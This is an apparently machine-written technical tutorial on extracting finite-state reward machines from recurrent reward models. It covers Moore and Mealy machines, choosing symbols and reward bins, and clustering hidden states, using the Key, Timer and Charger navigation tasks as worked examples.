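# Extracting finite-state machines from recurrent reward models

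## Recurrent reward models and the machines they are compared with

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step, receives a number called a reward after each step, and learns to maximise the total reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down a rule for the reward, so developers train a reward model, a neural network that learns from human or simulated judgements of behaviour and outputs a reward for each step. The sum of the rewards over one whole run of behaviour, or trajectory, is the return.

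Most reward models score one step at a time. A recurrent reward model also carries a vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next, so the current reward can depend on an event fifty steps earlier. People can't read that vector directly. A finite-state machine keeps track of the past with a few named states and a rule for moving between them, and a person can check it by hand. Extraction means building a finite-state machine whose outputs match the network's.

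Extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks is older than reward models. In the 1990s researchers trained small recurrent networks to recognise formal languages, accepting or rejecting strings of symbols according to a grammar, and then divided the networks' continuous memory into cells to recover an automaton. Omlin and Giles published one such procedure in 1996. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) applied the idea to recurrent policies, the networks that choose an agent's actions, and tested it on six Atari games. Most of the evidence about extraction still comes from language recognisers and policies. Unlike these networks, a reward model outputs a real number rather than an accept-or-reject decision or an action, and its training often supervises only sums of those numbers.

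### Why a reward can depend on history

The usual reward model has no memory. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, a network maps the features of each step to one number, and a clip's total is the sum of these numbers. A person compares pairs of clips, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between their totals into the probability that the person prefers one clip over the other. Training adjusts the network's weights to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices.

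Adding up independent step rewards assumes that the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. This assumption can fail even in simple tasks. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) uses a small grid-world office in which an agent earns 1 for reaching the office after visiting the coffee machine. The agent observes only its position, which doesn't show whether it has already visited the coffee machine, so the reward at the same position can be 1 or 0. A reward that depends on history in this way is non-Markovian.

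Human ratings can also depend on hidden information. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) describe gymnastics scores for a routine whose stages are hard to define in advance, and satisfaction ratings from the owner of an assistant robot whose mood changes from day to day. They also point to the peak-end rule, which says that people tend to rate an experience by its most intense moment and its ending. The mathematics is the same whether the hidden information is in the world or in the judge's head, but that information may only record events, not influence them. A key that makes later treasure valuable fits the framework, but a key that opens a door the agent could not otherwise pass does not, because the hidden fact then changes what happens next.

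### Learning step rewards from labels on whole trajectories

Early and colleagues write a trajectory as a sequence of $T$ steps, each with a state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$. At every step the hidden information updates, the step earns its reward $r_t$, and the return $G$ adds the rewards up:

$$h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t), \qquad r_t=R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}), \qquad G=r_0+r_1+\dots+r_{T-1}.$$

Here $h$ is the hidden information, $\delta$ is the rule that updates it, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. The reward depends on $h_{t+1}$, the memory after the update, so an event can affect the reward for the step on which it happens.

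The modeller knows neither $R$ nor $\delta$. The data are trajectories, each labelled only with its return. Training jointly fits a reward function, an update rule and a starting value to minimise the squared difference between each labelled return and the sum of the predicted step rewards. Early and colleagues recognised this as multiple instance learning, in which labels apply to bags of items and the learner has to work out what each item contributed.

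A model that gives every reward one step late would still match the return label on every trajectory whose last step has no reward, even though its step rewards would be wrong. Good return predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model's step rewards are correct, and an extracted machine has to reproduce the step rewards.

The labels in these experiments came from hand-written reward functions ("oracles"), so the evidence is about simulated judges. For each of four navigation tasks, the researchers collected 5,000 trajectories of 100 random actions and limited how many could have the same kind of outcome. They suggested using human labels as a next step.

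The comparison covers four networks. Each has a feature extractor, which turns the current state and action into a feature vector, and a head, which produces the output. Three of them connect the two with an LSTM, a recurrent layer whose learned gates control what its memory keeps and drops.

- The *Instance Space NN* has no memory. Its head sees the features of the current step and nothing else, which makes it the Markovian baseline.
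- The *Embedding Space LSTM* reads the whole trajectory, and its head turns the last hidden state into a return. Step rewards come afterwards, by subtraction: feed the head two successive hidden states and take the difference between the two partial returns.
- The *Instance Space LSTM* applies the head to the hidden state at every step, takes the output as that step's reward, and sums.
- The *CSC Instance Space LSTM* adds a skip connection, a wire that carries the current step's features around the LSTM and joins them to the hidden state before the head. On the navigation tasks the head receives 34 numbers, 32 of them features and two of them memory.

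The skip connection lets the hidden state represent only the past. Without it, the hidden state must also represent any present information that affects the reward. The model with the skip connection also reconstructed step rewards best on average.

An LSTM carries forward an output vector, which the head reads, and a cell vector, which the head does not read. When we divide the network's memory into states, "hidden state" means both vectors together, because both determine what the network does next.

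### Automata, Moore machines, Mealy machines and reward machines

Every machine here reads symbols, labels drawn from a finite set called the alphabet. Giantamidis and Tripakis (2016), in *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces*, define a finite-state machine by its input symbols $I$, output symbols $O$, states $Q$, an initial state $q_0$, a transition function $\delta: Q \times I \to Q$ that gives the next state, and an output function $\lambda$. The output function settles the type:

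- in a Moore machine, $\lambda: Q \to O$, so the output depends only on the state;
- in a Mealy machine, $\lambda: Q \times I \to O$, so the output depends on the state and on the symbol being read.

The appropriate machine for the language-recognising networks is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA accepts a sequence if it finishes in one of a marked set of states, so it is equivalent to a Moore machine that outputs 1 for accept and 0 for reject.

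A reward machine is a finite-state machine whose outputs are rewards. In *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), the input symbols are sets of events that are true at a given step ("at the coffee machine", "at the office"), and a labelling function determines them from the environment. The general form outputs a reward function at each step, while the simple form outputs a number that depends on the machine's state and the current symbol. The simple form is therefore a Mealy machine, and Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) define it that way in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Some newer work, including Parać and colleagues and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), attaches the reward to a pair of states, the one the machine leaves and the one it enters. The convention changes how many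 states a task needs, so a state count is hard to interpret unless the convention is stated.

Toro Icarte and colleagues show that such a machine can express any Markovian reward with one state. With more states, it can express any reward that depends on the past only through finitely many regular patterns, the kind a DFA can recognise. No finite machine can give a reward equal to the number of times the agent has visited a square, because that requires unlimited counting. Bounded counting is possible but soon requires many states. In Early and colleagues' Timer task, treasure gives a reward of −1 per step for the first fifty steps and +1 per step after that, and a Mealy machine needs 51 states to switch at the right step. Their Charger task, in which time spent in a charging zone raises the value of the treasure in increments of 0.02 up to 1, also needs 51 states.

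A machine's state stands in for the missing information that the reward depends on. If an agent observes the machine's current state along with the environment's, the reward is Markovian again, so standard learning algorithms apply.

### When two histories share a state

The number of states a machine needs to compute a reward depends on which histories it must distinguish. Two histories need separate states if some sequence of further symbols would earn different rewards after one than after the other. Otherwise, they can share a state. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) defines equivalence of Mealy states in this way: two states are equivalent when they give the same outputs on every input word.

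The Myhill-Nerode theorem uses this test to construct a machine. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) states the theorem for both DFAs and Mealy machines. A finite machine exists exactly when the test sorts all possible histories into finitely many classes, and these classes correspond to the states of the minimal machine, the one with the fewest states among all that behave identically. The thesis *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) derives the corollary that the minimal DFA for a language is unique. The theorem does not depend on where the histories came from, so it applies to a network's rewards as well as to a task's, as long as the network distinguishes finitely many classes, which a real-valued memory does not guarantee.

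The empty continuation counts for a Moore machine because the most recent reward is part of the state. For a Mealy machine, only continuations of at least one symbol count, because the most recent reward belongs to the previous transition.

Giantamidis and Tripakis also distinguish "minimal" from "smallest" machines. A minimal machine has the fewest states among machines that are equivalent on all sequences. A smallest machine has the fewest states among those that fit a given set of recorded traces, and two machines that fit the same traces may disagree everywhere else. Extraction from logged data yields, at best, a smallest machine.

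### The Key task

Early and colleagues' Key task places an agent in a unit square with a key zone near the bottom and a treasure zone near the top. Each step in the treasure zone gives a reward of 1 if the agent has already visited the key zone, and 0 otherwise. The network's only input is the agent's coordinates.

A simplified version replaces the coordinates with three symbols: `k` for a step in the key zone, `t` for a step in the treasure zone, and `n` for a step in neither. Each `t` pays 1 once `k` has occurred, and everything else pays 0. As a Mealy machine it has two states, starting in A:

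| State | on `k` | on `t` | on `n` |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no key yet | go to B, pay 0 | stay in A, pay 0 | stay in A, pay 0 |
| B: key held | stay in B, pay 0 | stay in B, **pay 1** | stay in B, pay 0 |

The machine needs at least two states because `t` gives a reward of 0 after the empty history and 1 after `k`. It doesn't need a third because, once the key has been collected, the same later inputs give the same rewards regardless of the earlier history.

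A Moore machine for the same task cannot attach the 1 to an arrow, so it has to split state B according to whether the latest symbol was `t`:

| State | Reward | on `k` | on `t` | on `n` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no key yet | 0 | B0 | A | A |
| B0: key held, latest symbol not `t` | 0 | B0 | B1 | B0 |
| B1: key held, latest symbol `t` | 1 | B0 | B1 | B0 |

On the sequence `t n k n t t n t`, the Mealy machine outputs rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, for a return of 3. The Moore machine moves through A, A, B0, B0, B1, B1, B0, B1 and outputs the same rewards if each step receives the reward of the state it enters. This convention matches the formulation above, where memory updates before the reward. Under the other common convention, each step receives the reward of the state it leaves, so every reward arrives one step later. Mixing the two conventions produces disagreements that come only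 from this difference in timing.

A machine that assigns rewards to pairs of states also needs three states here. With only A and B, a step into the treasure and a step across open floor would both go from B to B, so the machine could not assign a reward of 1 to the first and 0 to the second.

Some sequences of symbols never occur in the environment. The two zones are 0.4 apart vertically and a step moves the agent about 0.1, so several `n` steps separate any `k` from the next `t`. Xu and colleagues observe that different machines can encode the same reward function if they differ only on sequences the environment never produces. A machine that mishandled `k` followed immediately by `t` would contradict the table above, but the error would not matter in the actual task.

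### How the architecture decides which machine to extract

An Instance Space LSTM computes the reward from its hidden state alone, so it is a Moore machine with a continuous state. Suppose one has learned the Key task perfectly. It outputs 0 after `k n` and 1 after `k t`, so its hidden states after these two histories must differ, even though the histories have identical futures. A correct extraction finds at least three regions in its memory. Koul and colleagues extracted Moore machines from their policies because those policies also read the action from the hidden state.

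In the skip-connection model, by contrast, the head receives the current features directly, including whether the agent is in the treasure zone. The memory only has to record whether the key has been collected, so two regions are enough. The reward depends on both the memory and the current input, as the output of a Mealy machine does. (Strictly, the head reads the memory after the update, but the old memory and the current input determine the updated memory.) This holds only if the symbols capture everything in the features that affects the reward.

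Choosing the wrong machine type does serious harm only when a Moore machine, with one reward per region, is extracted from a skip-connection model. Suppose such a model is perfect and its memory falls into the regions A and B. Some steps in region B have reward 1 and others have reward 0. If B is labelled 0, the machine never gives a reward. If B is labelled 1, the machine also gives a reward for crossing open floor, so the example sequence gets a total reward of 6 instead of 3. Either way, the network would appear not to have learned the task, although it had learned it exactly. Attaching rewards to transitions fixes this, as does treating each pair of region and latest symbol as a separate state.

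The opposite mistake, extracting a Mealy machine from an Instance Space LSTM, is less serious. Moving each state's reward onto the transitions that lead into it turns any Moore machine into a Mealy machine, so the extracted machine still gives the right rewards. However, minimising it merges B0 and B1, even though they are distinct in the network's memory.

The Embedding Space LSTM is awkward in both forms. Its final hidden state has to determine the return, so its memory must keep a running total of rewarded steps. Grouping its hidden states would tend to produce a separate state for every total, and only minimisation on the differences between totals would merge them back into the small machine.

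All these counts are minimums. A trained network may store more in its memory than the task requires. For example, Early and colleagues' plots for the Key task show a skip-connection model whose memory separates "key" from "no key" and also sorts by horizontal position.

### Two comparisons

Whether an extracted machine matches the network is easy to confuse with whether the network matches the task. The first question concerns the quality of the extraction, which researchers measure as fidelity, meaning how often or how closely the machine's outputs agree with the network's. The second concerns the quality of the reward model.

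A reward model for the Key task could fail by giving a reward of 1 for every `t`, whether or not the key has been collected. This failure is plausible because Early and colleagues' sampling rule controlled how many trajectories never collected the key, but not how many of those entered the treasure zone, and a network learns to withhold the reward from the ones that did. A one-state machine would describe this network with perfect fidelity but be wrong about the task. On `n t t n`, the network and the machine both give 2, while the correct reward is 0. If someone extracted a machine from this network carelessly, using only traces in which the key comes first, they could arrive at the correct two-state machine, which agrees with the task everywhere. Anyone who checked only that agreement would conclude that the network had learned the Key rule, when it had learned nothing about keys.

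The comparisons also differ in whether a finite computation can settle them. If someone has written the task down as a machine, one can minimise that machine and the extracted one and check whether they are identical apart from the names of their states, a test that Giantamidis and Tripakis give for Moore machines. Finite testing cannot settle whether a machine matches a network. Kruger and colleagues point out that for any finite set of test sequences, some machine passes all of them and still differs from the hypothesised machine elsewhere. Test suites can rule out every alternative with up to a chosen number of extra states, but a recurrent network comes with no limit on how many states it uses.

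When the judges are human, nobody has the true machine to compare with the extracted one, so somebody has to read the extracted machine and decide whether it describes what they wanted. With simulated judges, the true machine can be known. In *RLAF* (2025), a known DFA generates the preferences from which the reward function is learned, so the right answer is available for checking.

Preferences add a further complication because they show which trajectory is better but not what either is worth. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) learns reward machines directly from comparisons, without a network in between. It distinguishes exact equivalence, where two functions give every sequence the same value, from order-respecting equivalence, where they only rank every pair of sequences the same way. A Key model trained on comparisons might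 give a reward of 0.7 per treasure step and still rank every trajectory correctly, so ranking is the fair standard for comparing such a model with the task. The machine extracted from the network should still reproduce the 0.7, because an agent trained on the network will receive its actual values.

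## Choosing the input symbols and reward levels

The Key model from the last section takes two coordinates and outputs a real number, so its input and reward can both be new at every step. A finite-state machine has a finite set of input symbols and reward levels. Before grouping hidden states, we therefore have to decide which observations count as the same symbol and which rewards count as the same level. Work on language recognisers can mostly skip this decision. For example, the networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) read strings over a fixed alphabet and either accept or reject them.

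### What the symbols must preserve

A labelling function assigns a symbol to each step. Together, the symbols have to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward, as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* requires. For extraction, this means the reward the network outputs, which may differ from the task's reward.

Suppose an analyst labels the Key task with `t` and `n` but forgets `k`. One agent crosses the key zone and climbs to the treasure, while another wanders over open floor for the same number of steps and then enters the treasure. Both trajectories become eight `n`s followed by a `t`. A network that has learned the task perfectly outputs 1 at the end of the first and 0 at the end of the second. No deterministic machine reading these symbols can match both outputs, because it gives only one output for each sequence. The network looks inconsistent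 because the analyst left out `k`.

Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, define a reward conflict as the same transition earning different rewards at different times. Their method adds machine states until no conflicts remain. Extra states can resolve a conflict only if the two sequences that produce it differ in some earlier symbol. If the sequences are identical, the analyst needs a finer alphabet. Before building an automaton, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, check for recorded sequences with identical symbols but different final outputs. If they find a pair, they try again with a finer alphabet.

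A small dataset passes this check too easily. Three symbols allow about 3.5 billion sequences of length 20, so recorded sequences may rarely coincide, and a large machine can fit the data by memorising them. Because an analyst can run the network on any input, a stricter test is to move each position in a recorded trajectory slightly, without leaving its symbol's region, and compare the rewards. A large change means that the symbols omit something the network uses. Small moves are safer than redrawing each position at random, which produces jumps that the environment would never allow.

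The regions the network learns may also differ from the task's. Early and colleagues plotted the learned reward for their Moving task, in which the treasure slides left and right, and found noise around the treasure's edges. A step just inside the real treasure zone can therefore be labelled `t` while the network gives it a reward of 0.6. The analyst can give the border strip its own symbol or leave border steps out of the comparison, but should say which.

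### Ways of obtaining symbols

A hand-written labelling function gives the most readable machine, because every transition has a name such as "key zone". But it can only include events that its writer thought of, which is a serious limit when the aim is to discover what a reward model responds to. With camera images it also needs a detector, which can make mistakes. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* points out that these mistakes lead to wrong machines. Its method, Prob-IRM, keeps a probability for each event and gives more weight to histories with little uncertainty. In the paper's experiments, agents using the learned machines outperformed agents with recurrent policies, despite the noisy labels.

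Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, remove the separate labelling function. Each arrow in their machines has a formula that tests the raw observation directly, and the machines matched the results of existing reward-machine methods. For the Key task, such a formula would be "x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.7 and 0.9". This suits reward models whose input is a few meaningful numbers, but a formula over pixels would be no easier to understand than the network.

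An analyst who doesn't know which events matter can divide the observation space into a grid. In the Key task, cells 0.1 wide align exactly with the edges of both zones and give 100 symbols, so the two-state transition table grows from 6 entries to 200. Cells 0.25 wide give only 16 symbols, but every cell that overlaps the treasure also contains open floor, so the missing-symbol problem returns.

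Clustering derives the regions from the data, but it groups observations by closeness rather than by their effect on reward. The key zone covers 4% of the square, so a clustering with few groups may not separate it from the floor around it. Clustering the output of the network's feature extractor is better. The observation reaches the memory and the head only through those features, so two steps with identical features must have identical effects. Koul and colleagues train an observation bottleneck to group observations this way, as part of a method covered below.

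**Intervals of real numbers.** Slimi and colleagues extract lattice automata, whose arrows carry boxes (one interval per input dimension) instead of single symbols. The analyst first partitions the input space into classes. The algorithm then arranges the recorded sequences in a tree, where sequences that pass through the same classes share a path. Each arrow's box is the smallest one containing the inputs that used it. Each tree state also has a box around the network's hidden states at that point. Two states that agree on accept or reject merge if the cosine distance between the centres of their hidden-state boxes is below a chosen threshold.

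This method was tested on recurrent networks trained to recognise seven languages over real numbers between −10 and 10. One of these accepts only sequences of numbers from 0 to 10, and another requires the counts of negative and non-negative numbers to differ by a multiple of three. The extracted automata had one to four states and 100% fidelity on all seven. But the languages depend only on whether each number is negative, so a single cut at zero is a perfect partition, whereas someone auditing a reward model doesn't know where to cut. The boxes do carry over well to reward models. If an arrow's box covers x from 0.43 to 0.58, an auditor can see how much of the treasure zone the data tested.

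**Learning symbols from rewards.** Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, start with a known machine and learn the labelling function. A neural network, the symbol grounder, reads the observation and outputs a probability for each symbol. The machine then runs on these probabilities:

$$q_t=\sum_j p_{t,j}\,(q_{t-1}T_j), \qquad r_t=q_tM.$$

Here $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of symbol $j$ at step $t$, $q_t$ is a row of probabilities over machine states, $T_j$ is the transition matrix for symbol $j$, and $M$ gives the probability of each reward value in each state. Every operation is differentiable, so training can adjust the grounder until the predicted rewards match the observed ones.

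Umili and colleagues tested the method on grid worlds, where the agent saw either its coordinates or a 64×64 image. Agents using the learned symbols earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks and almost as much as agents given the correct labelling function. Sparse rewards were not enough to train the grounder. If the agent must visit a pickaxe, lava and a door in any order, a single reward at the end shows only that the last observation was one of the three. They therefore used rewards that rose as the machine approached its goal.

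Even perfect data cannot always identify the symbols. Umili and colleagues study reasoning shortcuts, which are renamings of the symbols that leave every reward unchanged. In the task above, pickaxe, lava and door can swap names, and each of the two irrelevant symbols (gem and empty cell) can take either one's name. That makes 24 indistinguishable namings, including the right one, out of 3,125 possible. The average across their simpler group of tasks was 27. Symbols learned from a reward model's outputs therefore show what role an event plays in the reward, but a person still has to look at the observations behind each symbol to find out what the event is.

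Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn the transition and reward matrices too. As a temperature setting is lowered, each row of probabilities moves towards a single 1 and the rest 0, so the model approaches an ordinary Moore machine. They compared it with recurrent networks on coordinates and images, with five runs per task. Their model generally earned more reward, and the gap was widest on tasks that included something to avoid, where every violation produced an immediate penalty. Whether the model was allowed 5 or 30 states made little difference.

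These results concern policy learning, and the comparison measures the agent's reward rather than agreement with an existing network. To use the method for extraction, an analyst would train it on the reward model's outputs instead of the environment's. The method would also need the right number of symbols (Dewidar and Umili supplied five) and a finite list of reward values, which a reward model doesn't provide.

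For a reward model with low-dimensional inputs, a sensible approach is to start with hand-written labels, run the perturbation test, and then split any symbols that fail it. Learned symbols are worth the effort when nobody can write a labelling function, as with images.

### Why rewards need bins

Real-valued outputs rarely repeat exactly, so the extraction needs a rule for when two rewards are the same. Treating rewards within 0.05 of each other as equal makes the extracted machine depend on the order in which the algorithm processes them. For example, 0.04 matches both 0.00 and 0.08, but 0.00 and 0.08 don't match each other. If the algorithm starts from 0.04, it groups all three together, but if it starts from 0.00, it leaves out 0.08.

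Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, analyse this problem for language models, which output a probability for each possible next symbol. They show that grouping by closeness within a threshold does not give a unique partition, while grouping by an equivalence relation does. They therefore divide the output range into fixed intervals and treat two outputs as equal when they fall in the same one. For a reward model, two histories then share a state when their rewards fall in the same interval after every continuation, and the Myhill-Nerode argument still applies.

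One of their examples shows how a tolerance can mislead, and it applies directly to rewards. Suppose the tolerance is 0.15 and a network outputs 0.4 on some steps and 0.6 on the others, with ever-longer gaps between the 0.4s. A one-state machine that always outputs 0.5 is within the tolerance on every step. But 0.4 and 0.6 are more than 0.15 apart, and because the gaps are irregular, infinitely many histories have futures that don't match one another. Comparing the network's histories would therefore never produce a finite set of states, even though a one-state machine stays close to the network on every sequence.

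Two rewards in the same bin of width 0.1 differ by at most 0.1, but nearly equal rewards, such as 0.499 and 0.501, can land in different bins. Carrasco and colleagues place bin edges at regular fractions starting from 0. The edge at 0 causes no problem for probabilities, which are never negative. But a reward model's outputs scatter on both sides of 0, so an edge there would split the most common reward between two bins.

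Splitting one reward level between two bins can also add many states. Suppose a Key model predicts a reward of 0.999 for treasure at the first step, and the prediction drifts up to 1.001 by step 100. With a bin edge at 1, a faithful machine has to count to about fifty to know when the reward changes bins, although the drift is only 0.002. Plotting the rewards first and putting edges in the empty stretches avoids this. Early and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.001 for their skip-connection model's step rewards on Key, a typical error of about 0.03, so one edge at 0.5 would leave plenty of room. Moving the edges slightly and extracting again is a quick check, because states that appear or vanish came from the edges.

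The bin width has to fit the model's scale, and models trained on comparisons have no natural scale. Early and colleagues divided the targets for their Lunar Lander task by 100 to keep training stable, so the largest step reward, 2.2, became 0.022. A bin from −0.025 to 0.025 would then hold every correct reward and reduce the model to one state with a constant output.

Errors from binning the rewards add up over a trajectory, whatever value represents each bin. If bins are 0.1 wide and the machine outputs the midpoint, each step can be off by 0.05, and the return over 100 steps can be off by 5. Outputting the average of the recorded rewards in each bin usually reduces the error, but the analyst should still compare the machine with the reward model on returns as well as on individual steps.

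### Rewards that vary under the same symbols

Bins work when rewards cluster tightly. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) covers environments whose rewards are themselves noisy. In its Mining task, an agent fetches equipment, digs up ore and sells it at a fluctuating price. The same sequence of events can earn a reward of 0.95 one time and 1 another, so no ordinary reward machine fits both. If no sequence repeats, an ordinary machine can fit the data, but it grows larger to fit the noise.

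Each transition of a stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution over a bounded interval. The learning algorithm requires a bound $\epsilon$ on the noise. A constraint solver searches for the smallest machine in which every observed reward lies within $\epsilon$ of the mean on the corresponding transition, starting with one-state machines. On Mining and a crop-farming task, the method learned good policies, while a learner built for noise-free rewards kept trying larger machines until it ran out of time. Without noise, the methods performed equally well.

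A reward model is a fixed function, so the same observations always give the same reward. But the symbol `t` covers a whole zone, and the reward may be 0.97 in one part of it and 1.03 in another. The machine receives only `t`, so this variation looks like noise, and an output of "0.97 to 1.03" describes it accurately. Early and colleagues trained their navigation models with dropout, which randomly disables units, so an analyst who forgets to switch it off will add real noise.

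The spread of rewards within a symbol stops resembling random noise once an agent starts to optimise. Corazza and colleagues prove that two stochastic machines with the same average rewards lead to the same best policy, so a learner only has to get the averages right. That works when the variation comes from something the agent can't influence, such as market prices. But an agent can choose where in the treasure zone to stand, and if one corner gives a reward of 1.03, training will tend to send it there. The spread within a symbol is therefore worth investigating, and a wide spread calls for a finer symbol.

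Their method also requires that noise doesn't hide the difference between reward levels. Rewards drawn uniformly from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0 to 1 break this condition, because the first range lies inside the second and their averages differ. Key satisfies it easily, since 0.03 is small next to the gap between 0 and 1. Charger doesn't, because its levels are only 0.02 apart and the Instance Space LSTM's typical error on its step rewards was about 0.07.

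### Whether a small machine exists

Some rewards need many states however well the analyst chooses symbols and bins. The exact rules that Early and colleagues give for their tasks fix the minimum for a Mealy machine, whose rewards sit on the arrows:

| Task | What the machine must remember | States | Reward levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | whether the agent has the key | 2 | 2 |
| Timer | steps so far, up to 50 | 51 | 3 |
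| Charger | charge from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.02 | 51 | 51 |
| Moving | where the treasure is and which way it is heading | 80 | 2 |
| Dial | a real number | no finite number | unlimited |

By the test for shared states, a Mealy machine for the Timer task needs 51 states, one for each history length from 0 to 50. If two histories in this range have different lengths, we can add the same symbols to both: `n`s until the longer one reaches 50 steps, then a `t`. The longer history now earns +1 and the shorter one −1, so they need separate states. An Instance Space LSTM, whose rewards belong to states, needs 102. The trained skip-connection model takes two steps to switch from −1 to +1 instead of one. If the in-between reward gets its own level, a faithful Mealy machine has 52 states, and the extra one describes an error in the network.

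Timer's machine has 51 states, but a person can describe it in a sentence because it is a single chain of identical waiting states followed by a switch. Moving is harder because the treasure shifts by 0.02 per step, so the symbols have to divide its path into strips 0.02 wide. This requires 51 symbols and over 4,000 table entries.

Coarser rewards don't necessarily give a much smaller machine. In Charger, Early and colleagues describe the charge as continuous, but the rule allows only 51 values. Rounding the rewards into ten bins 0.1 wide still leaves 46 states, because only the six highest levels merge. Charges of 0.02 and 0.04, for example, start in the same bin but fall into different bins after three more charging steps, so they need separate states.

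A smaller machine with $m$ states can count at most the first $m-1$ charging steps and must treat all higher charges alike, so its worst error on the treasure's value is at least $(1-0.02(m-1))/2$. This bound is 0.4 for eleven states, hardly better than the 0.49 for two. Even a 51-state machine only approximates an LSTM trained on Charger, because nothing forces the LSTM to raise its charge in equal steps or to stop exactly at 1.

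Dial is one of Early and colleagues' toy datasets. Each input moves a hidden dial by any real amount $m$ and supplies a value $v$, and the reward is the new dial position $d$ times $v$. No finite-state machine can store $d$, but a weighted automaton can, because it carries a vector of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix for each symbol, and outputs a weighted sum of the entries. If $m$ and $v$ take finitely many values, an automaton with the vector $(1, d, dv)$ reproduces Dial exactly. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) extracts such automata from recurrent networks with real-valued outputs. Its method fits a map from hidden states to the automaton's vectors and searches for sequences on which the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. The extracted automaton is compact but has no named states to inspect, so it is a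 fallback for rewards that accumulate without limit.

To find out which case applies, an analyst can extract machines with increasing numbers of states and compare their errors. If the error drops sharply at two or three states and stays low, a small machine fits the network well. If it falls a little with each added state, the network is counting or storing a continuous quantity.

### Which sequences to record

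The training trajectories are too narrow, though they are the obvious place to start. Early and colleagues' navigation models learned from random actions, whereas a trained agent might stand in the charging zone for fifty steps and then head straight for the treasure. The filters that balanced the data also sorted trajectories by task outcome. For Key, the filters capped trajectories without the key at 25%, those with the key but no treasure at 25%, and those that reached the treasure after the key at 50%, so visits to the treasure without the key can still be rare. Training also pushed the network to fit these trajectories, so its mistakes are more likely to occur on other inputs.

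Four further sources fill the gaps:

- trajectories from agents trained on the reward model, including early and half-trained ones, because these show the behaviour that the model will actually score;
- hand-designed probes like those of Early and colleagues, who sent agents into the Timer treasure too early, too late, and in and out around the switch;
- runs longer than the training length, since a loop in the extracted machine implies that the network behaves the same way forever;
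- extensions of recorded sequences, each chosen to settle a particular transition.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, formalise the last idea for a harder problem, in which the learner sees states and policies but no rewards or labels. They work out which trajectories are sufficient to recover the machine, then request extensions instead of collecting everything. With a reward model, these requests take little compute. For the two-state Key machine, six short sequences cover all six transitions: `n t`, `t t`, `k t`, `k n t`, `k t t` and `k k t`. The final `t` in each shows which state the transition led to. In the real environment, the sequences need extra `n`s between zones. The six sequences are sufficient only if the network has no more than two states, so a real recording needs longer and more varied sequences.

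Hyde and Santos had a learning agent collect the data, reasoning that recorded trajectories may not represent the true reward. Whenever a new trajectory contradicted the current machine, they added it to the data and solved for a new machine. In a grid-world office, this method recovered the correct number of states on three of four tasks. The fourth task required delivering both coffee and mail, which the agent could collect in either order. Sometimes the agent settled on one order and never tried the other, and the machines averaged only about 3.2 states.

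## Grouping hidden states by grid or clustering

A finite-state machine can't use the recorded hidden states directly. A hundred trajectories of 100 steps give 10,000 of them, and usually no two are identical. The oldest extraction methods divide the space of hidden states into regions and treat each region as one machine state. This partition relies on the clustering hypothesis that hidden states close together lead to the same outputs after any further input.

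### From recorded vectors to a machine

For a reward model, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on every recorded sequence. At each step, save the hidden state before the step, the symbol, the reward and the hidden state after the step.
2. Divide the saved hidden states into regions.
3. For each region and symbol, find where the next hidden states fall and draw an arrow to that region, with its reward.
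4. If one region and symbol lead to two regions, or to two reward bins, resolve the conflict.
5. Minimise the machine by merging states that behave identically.

For an LSTM, the saved vector is the output vector and the cell vector joined end to end, as in the experiments in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023). The output vector alone can hide a difference between histories. When the gate that scales it is near 0, histories with and without the key could have the same output vector, and the difference would appear only when the gate opened again.

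Suppose an analyst divides the memory of a skip-connection Key model into four regions, because it tracks the agent's horizontal position as well as the key. Regions 1 and 2 are "no key, left" and "no key, right", and regions 3 and 4 are "key, left" and "key, right". In the recordings, `n` leads from region 3 back to itself on 950 steps and to region 4 on the 50 steps when the agent crosses the middle. This is a transition conflict, since a deterministic machine allows only one transition from region 3 on `n`. According to the thesis *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, the usual remedy is to keep the most frequent transition, which here leads back to region 3.

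Minimisation starts by grouping states that give the same rewards. Regions 1 and 2 pay 0 on every symbol, while regions 3 and 4 pay 1 on `t`, so there are two groups. The algorithm then splits any group whose members go to different groups on the same symbol, and repeats until nothing changes. Here nothing needs splitting, so the result is the two-state Key machine. (Arrows that no recorded sequence used stay blank and complicate this step, a problem that returns with the quantized bottleneck.)

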